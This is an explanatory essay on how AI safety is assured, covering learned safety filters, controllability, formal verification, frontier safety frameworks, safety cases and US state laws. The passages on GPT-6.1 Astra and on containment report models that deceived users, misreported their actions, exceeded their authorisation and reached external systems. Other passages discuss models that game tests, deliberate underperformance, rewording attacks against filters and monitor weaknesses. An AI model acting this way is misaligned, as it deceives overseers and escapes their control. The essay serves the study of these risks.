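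Suppose the user has $3,000, needs $2,000 a month and expects no income soon. The agent proposes a course that costs $600 now and commits the user to another $600 next week. After the first payment the user would still have a margin of $400 above the $2,000, so a check of the current balance would find no problem. But even in the best case the margin would later fall to −$200, so the filter should reject the purchase now, while the user can still avoid it.

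Most existing guardrails block text that they classify as unsafe. Pandya and colleagues object that refusing to act can be dangerous too. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, blocking its output may cause a crash. Their filter therefore includes a fallback policy, which supplies a different action when the monitor rejects the one the model proposed. The filter needs no access to the model's weights, so it can be used with several models.

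They train the monitor and the fallback together, with a variant of Q-learning:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ ℓ(s′), max_b Q(z′, b) }

Here z is the encoded history, a the proposed output, s′ the next state of the world and z′ the next encoding. Ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards, while this version tracks the worst margin. The filter allows the proposed output if its Q is positive, and otherwise replaces it with the output that has the highest Q.

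The tests used three simulated settings, in which a language model drove a car, shopped online or advised a human driver. Monitors trained on what happened in the simulation predicted failures more accurately than monitors trained on labelled text, and the agents did their tasks no worse. The agents also balanced safety and efficiency better with the fallback policy than with refusal alone.

### Why the learned filter gives no hard guarantee

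Some of the guarantee disappears before any network makes a mistake. RL algorithms need γ to be below one for their usual convergence argument, but that makes the filter optimistic. In the shopping example, suppose that the second payment is $420, so the balance ends $20 too low. With γ = 0.9,

Q = 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × (−20) = 22

and the filter allows the purchase. With γ = 0.99, Q is about −16 and the filter rejects it. Designers can remove most of this error by choosing γ very close to one.

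Chance causes a similar problem, because Pandya and colleagues' undiscounted equation averages the future value over what might happen next. If a purchase is equally likely to lead to a worst margin of $500 or −$100, the average is $200, so the purchase can pass even though it leads to failure half the time. They mention a stricter version that requires every state consistent with the agent's information to be safe. That is closer to what a control theorist means by a hard constraint, and it would make the agent more cautious.

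The network also makes errors of its own. Hsu and colleagues' theorem about a perfect filter assumes that the safe set is known exactly. Even Lunardi and colleagues, who could check their learned set against a good physical model of a robot arm, found states where it failed. No one could run such a check on an agent that reads web pages, because it has no equations of motion.

Language models also face attackers who search for the filter's mistakes by rewording a request, whereas the gusts of wind that disturb a vehicle aren't aimed at its weak points. If a monitor misses one dangerous request in 100, and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries 300 versions will get at least one through about 95% of the time. In practice the misses are probably not independent, because one wording that works suggests others, and this makes the attacker's job easier.

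The filter's design comes from control theory, but the evidence for it consists of scores on simulated tasks. Those scores are a reasonable basis for preferring the filter to a text classifier, but they can't show that the agent will never empty the account.

### What a prompt can make a model produce

Control engineers often ask whether they can steer a system to a target at all before they design a controller. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked this about language and image models. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the user's prompts are the commands and a measurement of the reply, such as its length or formality, is the output. An output is reachable from a given starting prompt if some sequence of further prompts produces it. The model is controllable over a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting prompt.

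Nobody can derive these sets from the network's weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They divide the possible measurements into N bins and draw m prompts at random. If an output falls in a certain bin with probability at least p, the chance of missing that bin every time is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

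m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and the theorem also requires at least N samples. For ten levels of formality, with p and δ both at 0.05, 104 samples are enough.

This guarantee holds for any model, and its only assumption about the output is that the measurement stays within known bounds. That makes it much easier to apply than the guarantees in safe Bayesian optimisation, which require engineers to supply a norm they can't estimate. In the experiments, models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and the results varied a lot with the model and the task.

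The theorem doesn't cover anything rarer than p, which leaves a gap for safety. Cheng and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with the stated confidence. With two bins, "toxic" and "non-toxic", 368 samples without a toxic reply show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies are toxic. To show that fewer than one in a million are, a tester would need about 3.7 million samples. The probabilities also depend on how the tester draws the prompts, and an attacker won't draw them the same way.

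Controllability is also not always desirable. A user benefits from being able to make any reply more formal, but if prompts can control toxicity just as freely, anyone can make the model's replies toxic.

Other researchers want to certify harmful behaviour more directly. PLDI's *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at a programming languages conference, describes frameworks that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. According to the abstract, these frameworks offer stronger guarantees about unseen cases than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Such certificates could improve on test scores, but their value would still depend on how well the certified cases match real use.

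### Correcting a model while it runs

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe the whole generative model as a set of nested dynamical systems. In one example, a user asks a model to book a flight to Boston. Inside the network, information moves between the tokens of the request, and each layer transforms the previous layer's output. The model then generates its reply one token at a time. On the slowest timescale, the user answers and the conversation continues. Each process has a state that changes step by step, so in principle a controller could measure and correct it.

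Some advocates of feedback control argue against relying on retraining because safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings, and nobody can list all the combinations before training. A feedback controller, they argue, can respond to what is actually happening. They point out that engineers could govern jet engines without a complete mathematical description of them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them.

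Trained models often behave well in situations that their developers never listed, so the argument works better against certifying behaviour through training than against training itself. The jet engine comparison also has a weakness. Temperature and rotation speed have reliable sensors and agreed limits, but a controller that keeps a model honest would need a way to measure honesty, probably another learned network with its own errors.

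Feedback can also do damage, as in Rohrs's simulations, where the adaptation itself drove a stable plant towards instability. Amo Alonso and Pavone acknowledge that language models are far larger and more nonlinear than the plants of classical control, and propose separate controllers for the different levels, each with its own kind of guarantee. Their article provides a common mathematical description and working code, but doesn't yet show that the combined controllers would keep a deployed model within limits.

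### Towards Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed the most ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

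The vehicle in front of the wall already has all of these. Its world model is the equation of motion with gusts of at most half a metre, its specification is to stay half a metre from the wall, and its proof comes from recursive feasibility. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to do the same for far more complicated systems. They accept proofs that the probability of harm is below some bound, as well as proofs that it is zero.

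Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two parts well enough. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that guaranteed safety goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge, because its supporters expect very strong proofs about the real world, which nobody has produced even for today's drones. ACAS Xu fits this criticism, because correct proofs about its networks did not rule out collisions.

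Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a lead maintainer of the software testing library Hypothesis, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. A proof addresses only the gap between specification and implementation. With Hypothesis, a programmer states a property instead of writing a full specification, and the library searches for inputs that break it.

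The gap between the property and the specification is especially wide for harm. "Don't hit the wall" can be written as one inequality, but "Don't manipulate the user" would need a formula that separates manipulation from honest persuasion, even in conversations nobody has imagined yet. Supporters of formal methods often accept that specifications can fall short in this way. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, which favours using formal methods to harden infrastructure, states that proofs provide assurance that an implementation meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

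Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered the critics in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the essay's specific points and accepted that the low use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected past experience to be a poor guide, because AI systems would become much better at mathematics within a decade, just as society faces more powerful adversaries. Defenders also argue that engineers already have design rules that produce reliable bridges. Anyone can check a proof that a design follows those rules, without trusting an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt.

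The prediction about mathematics has held up well, and better theorem proving removes one obstacle, the labour of writing proofs. But the critics' main objection was about specifications, and people still have to decide what to prove. The argument from design rules is convincing where good rules exist. Bridge builders learned theirs from a long history of collapses, but no comparable rules exist for an AI system that advises millions of people.

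### Safeguarded AI changes course

The British government's research agency ARIA has funded an attempt to carry out such ideas since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains how much the plan has changed. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets it act only when its actions pass verification.

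The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann, who directs it and co-wrote the 2024 proposal, gives two reasons for the change. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the strand on machine learning and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper also came to look less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

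Much of the technical plan would be familiar to a control theorist. A specification can be an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. AI systems search for certificates such as Lyapunov functions, and a small trusted program checks them, because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. Later applications may combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, as the Simplex architecture does.

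An AI that writes a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, since the checker rejects faulty proofs. But Ammann notes that people then have to audit the specifications and assumptions very carefully. Part of the programme studies how they could do this, and another part studies how the people affected should decide what level of risk is acceptable. According to the thesis, the benefits still depend partly on how reliable and aligned the AI systems are. ARIA continues to monitor whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

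The change of plan shows that the original route to agreement was too slow to keep up with AI progress. It is weaker evidence about whether the mathematics could work, because the programme still includes physical systems and had not yet tested the full idea on a large one.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Work published in October 2026 showed that cybersecurity was a sensible place to start. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from the company and the verification firm Theorem describe how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith comments in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) that formal verification had previously been too expensive for almost everyone.

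All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test already contains the code that feeds an input to the library. Claude's task was to prove that the program wouldn't crash on any input, since fuzzing only covers the inputs tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

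The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could try them all.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes proofs that run to about 180 million lines for the Rocq proof checker, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions (about 33 lines per instruction). The proofs are too long to review by hand, but manual review is unnecessary because Rocq checks every step.

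Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard. This is a stronger result than a proof that the code never crashes, which would not show that its output is correct, since a compression program could avoid crashing by returning an empty file for every input.

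The proofs concern compiled code for a RISC-V processor, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, approves of this because compilers have many bugs, but notes that readers must still trust the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to name the verified property instead of calling software "formally verified". Even the famous verified operating system kernel seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert turned out to have bugs.

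Tolmach and Klaus (2026) take a similar view in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a verification company. They think AI has moved the bottleneck from constructing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Control theorists will recognise this problem from SafeOpt, whose safety guarantee depends on an assumed norm bound.

### Why code is easier to verify than a language model

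Proofs about ordinary programs can cover enormous numbers of inputs because the programs have a regular structure. If a loop reads a file one byte at a time, a proof can show that each pass leaves the memory in a valid state, and the same argument covers every byte. A trained network also repeats simple arithmetic, but researchers know of no similar step-by-step argument that connects this arithmetic to whether its replies are harmless. The number of possible inputs is not the main difference. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, far fewer than the number of possible 64 MB files.

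Proofs about code can also use a nearly perfect world model. Processor designers publish what each instruction does and build the hardware to match, so a theorem about the instructions usually holds for the real machine. For a robot, engineers have to estimate friction and wind. A theorem about the effects of a language model's advice would need a model of how people react to it.

Programmers agree that a library shouldn't crash or overwrite memory. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to its seat, for which there are guidelines and tastes but no formula. Most of what people want from a chat model is, like a good user interface, hard to specify precisely.

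A language model does run on ordinary code, however, and several projects aim to verify that code. Keystone, which ARIA funds through its new cybersecurity call, has collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL and is building verified software for serving language models to users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the faults this software should prevent, such as a leak between two customers whose queries share a processor. The paper also quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A RAND report, as summarised in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), examines whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

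Verified infrastructure can still restrict what an unverified model does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, gives the example of proving that an agent can operate only within approved systems. If the shopping assistant has no access to the savings account, it can't empty that account, however badly its learned filter performs. Control theorists want this kind of hard constraint, and it doesn't require a definition of harm. But it doesn't prevent harm through the channels that the agent needs for its work. A verified server would still deliver a model's dangerous medical advice, and the agenda acknowledges that formal verification can't eliminate all risks.

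## What laboratories and laws accept as evidence of safety

Nobody has proved that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, will behave safely once millions of people use it. Companies still release these models, and state laws have begun to regulate how they decide to do so. By late 2026, the companies' usual evidence of safety was a set of test results, a list of safeguards and, increasingly, a written argument connecting the two.

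### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for recognising when a model has become dangerous and what to do then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found much the same parts in the policies of three developers:

1. Thresholds. The company picks a kind of harm and describes the ability that would make it much more likely. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "High" if it could widen existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones.
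2. Evaluations. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability before release, and often during training and after release too.
3. Safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold, the company adds protections such as refusal training, filters and tighter security.
4. A decision. Managers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and halt development or release if they are not.

An internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses the model and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of three companies' plans from 2025. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal safety councils.

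Testers can't measure most of a model's dangerous abilities directly. They can't ask a novice to make a pathogen with the model's help, for example, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory problems. Somebody then has to judge what a score on the substitute implies about the real task.

A threshold in these frameworks also differs from a hard constraint, because a model that crosses it can still go on sale with more safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026.

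Outside testers had some influence on that release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of the model from 26 October. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

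The difference matters because developers rely on several layers of protection. If the filters missed one dangerous request in 100, and the model answered one in 100 of those, one in 10,000 would get an answer. If the model never refused, one in 100 would. But the lower figure holds only if the two layers fail independently, and a wording that gets past the filters may well get past the model too. The perfect score after the repair is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI repaired the model after seeing its results on the same test.

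### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than the previous one and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions. Ray (2026), in TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

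The model had improved on what Jain called "laziness". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the problem as balancing greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Suppose an agent has to repair a program but lacks permission to open a file. A lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one may look for another way to open it. A score that counts only finished repairs would favour the persistent agent. Safe RL researchers separate reward from cost for the same reason.

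OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on an earlier model, shows what such tests look like. Nearly all the evidence in its alignment chapter is measured behaviour. The chapter covers whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about code or a broken search tool, or exploits a honeypot (a deliberately planted temptation) while working on hard hacking problems. It also includes simulations of real coding work inside OpenAI and tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

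The decision is good evidence that measured behaviour can stop a commercially important release. Jain's statement includes no failure rate or pass mark, so it is hard to tell how strict the standard was. The reported reasons fall outside the three categories for which OpenAI publishes capability ratings, so the decision seems to have depended on a broader judgement about the model's conduct.

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem that drone testers don't have. The GPT-6 card has sections on this behaviour, which OpenAI calls metagaming. If a model misbehaved in 5% of real tasks but recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved perfectly in those, its measured rate would be 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. Running more of the same tests would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

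### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that must explain why a system's scores justify its release, which a list of scores alone leaves the reader to work out. Some road-vehicle standards already require one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

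Here is a short invented case for a model that can operate a computer:

- Claim: the model can't break into a well-defended company network without human help.
- Argument: the practice networks are easier than real ones, so a model that fails on them will fail on real ones.
- Evidence: in 50 attempts on each of 20 practice networks, the model never got in.
- Assumptions: the practice networks really are easier, the testers drew out the model's full ability, the model did not fail on purpose, and nobody will give it better tools later.

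A thousand failures show with 95% confidence that the success rate on such tasks is below about 0.3% per attempt. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts could still expect up to 30 successes, so the evidence doesn't support the word "can't" without a further argument. The assumptions also need evidence, and the assumption that the failures weren't deliberate is particularly hard to check.

Lee and colleagues describe such arguments from inability as an innovation of frontier AI. These arguments stop working as models improve. A company that has rated its model Critical for cybersecurity can't argue that the model is bad at hacking, so it has to argue that its safeguards will hold. That is much harder to test, because people will keep looking for ways around them.

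Safety cases come from safety engineering. British regulators began requiring them for nuclear plants and, after an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, for offshore installations. They don't always work. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official Nimrod Review (2009) found that those who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. They took that record as proof of safety and wrote the safety case to fit it.

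In *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases could help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and list open questions about method. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Two years later, OpenAI moved towards accepting the point about development. On the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

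According to the Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), OpenAI's training safety guidelines require documentation that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

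The dissent report is a sensible remedy for the Nimrod problem, though its author works for the same company. The monitoring requirement is harder to meet. OpenAI wants high recall, meaning that the monitor should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. Suppose that 100 of 10 million agent sessions contain serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly 99% of its alerts would be mistaken. Staff may start to dismiss alerts without reading them carefully, and that would not trigger the automatic pause. The recall figure also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the testers thought to include.

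### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and response to incidents. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

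The statute requires no proof of safety. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, but it sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be. A company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can penalise it for not following the framework it wrote.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them. These duties concern procedure and disclosure, and a company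 can meet them without proving anything about its model or estimating the probability of a disaster.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's definition covers much smaller disasters.

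This arrangement makes it easier to see what a company has promised, but the company can change the promise. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Here the company was tightening its rules in response to an incident, as one would want, but under competitive pressure a company might loosen them instead. An auditor could check that a company had followed its current framework, but this would be only weak evidence that the framework was strict enough.

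Other industries that use safety cases have numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that a member of the public should face at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by a large industrial plant, and regulators push operators to keep the risk well below that. AI companies have adopted safety cases without such limits. This is fairly reasonable, because nobody knows how to calculate such a probability for a new language model, and a made-up figure could mislead people more than no figure.

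### Safety scores that follow capability

If the evidence consists mainly of scores, its value depends heavily on what the scores measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They collected many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to give each model a single capability score, a weighted sum of its results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

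A rank correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the bottom two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. If the safety ranking is exactly reversed, ρ is −1.

Around half of the safety benchmarks often captured abilities closely tied to general capability and to the amount of computation in training. The pattern differed by area:

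| Relation to general capability | Areas |
|---|---|
| Strong and positive | alignment, truthfulness, oversight of work that people can't easily check, resistance to fixed sets of misleading inputs |
| Fairly weak | bias, resistance to attacks adapted to the model, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Negative | sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), weaponisation risk |

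A safety score that correlates strongly with capability can still be accurate. A model that gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more is more truthful, and its users benefit. But the company may only have trained a bigger model, and reporting the improvement as a success for its safety research would then be what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The negative correlations are more worrying for a release decision because they suggest that some dangers grow with capability unless someone addresses them.

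The events of 2026 fit this mixed picture. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor and reportedly more deceptive, so OpenAI's alignment tests can't be measuring only general ability. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on refusals than the comparable version of GPT-6 Astra, although SecureBio found no distinct increase in its biological abilities. These two cases come from one company and don't replicate the correlation study across many models, but they suggest that tests of specific conduct can reveal differences between models that a capability score would miss.

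Ren and colleagues call alignment theory, which has shaped many of the field's priorities, counterproductive as a guide to research. They do not call for more theorems, but write that "Science through empirical measurement should take its place." In 2017, Recht and Rahimi had likewise asked machine learning researchers for better experiments.

### Evidence for a system without a usable model

People usually defend behavioural evidence by saying that nothing better exists. Lee and colleagues explain why developers of language models can't start from equations and error bounds as control theorists do. They train a model towards a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour changes with the prompt, further training and the software around it. A business that builds on another company's model may not know when that model has changed.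 On this view, requiring a safety theorem before release would mean that no model could be released.

This is right as a description of the available evidence. Lee and colleagues still list formal methods among the kinds of evidence for a safety case, but no current proof covers what most people worry about in a chat model.

The best available evidence may still not be good enough. Developers who don't fully understand a system can still limit what it can do, as engineers did on the X-62A. AI developers do some of this too. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with sandboxes at the research stage. A sandbox is closer to a hard constraint than a refusal rate is, because it blocks access however the model behaves.

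The sandboxes must contain the models being tested, however, and in 2026 they sometimes did not. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. NPR reports that in September the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. Containment relies on assumptions about what a model can do, and those assumptions are most likely to fail for a model that is good at hacking.

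### Where these norms come from

The arrangement resembles machine learning in its use of tests and control theory in its demand for stated assumptions, but these resemblances are poor evidence that either field's view prevailed. Documenting a link would require evidence such as the same people, an explicit citation or borrowed mathematics.

| Practice in 2026 | Documented source | Resemblance in control theory |
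|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | aviation, rail, nuclear power | a theorem with stated assumptions |
| Behavioural test scores | machine learning benchmarks | performance tests on hardware |
| Sandboxes, red teams, honeypots | computer security | keeping a system in a safe set |
| Danger levels with matching precautions | biosafety levels for laboratories | levels of constraint |
| Automatic pause after an ignored alert | none stated | a backup controller |

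The best-documented ancestor of frontier AI safety cases is safety engineering. OpenAI's guidelines compare them with safety cases in "other safety-critical industries", and Lee and colleagues cite the earlier literature on claims, arguments and evidence. The University of York also links the two fields. Tim Kelly developed a widely used notation for safety arguments there in the 1990s, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also at York, reconsider the foundations of frontier safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

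AI laboratories took much of their safety vocabulary from computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how. OpenAI calls its layered protections "defence in depth", a standard term in both computer security and nuclear safety. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it had loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels.

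Safe reinforcement learning has a clear link to the frontier companies through Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and co-wrote both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym. At least one leader of a frontier company therefore knew the field's formal constraints well, but this doesn't show that anyone used them to write a safety framework. Safe RLHF applied the mathematics to language models by limiting average cost, but the companies' frameworks have no equivalent limit. Their thresholds are described in words, and managers weigh the evidence without a formula.

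Control theory's documented contributions, such as learned safety filters for agents, are so far research projects rather than release requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* called for a standard much closer to a control theorist's, and none of the three state laws is known to have adopted it. An indirect influence is still plausible. Control engineers helped build the aircraft and reactors for which safety engineers wrote safety cases, and a safety case for a flight control system would normally include the controller's stability margins. A historian would have to follow citations and drafts, or interview the people who wrote the frameworks, to establish how much of that reached AI companies.
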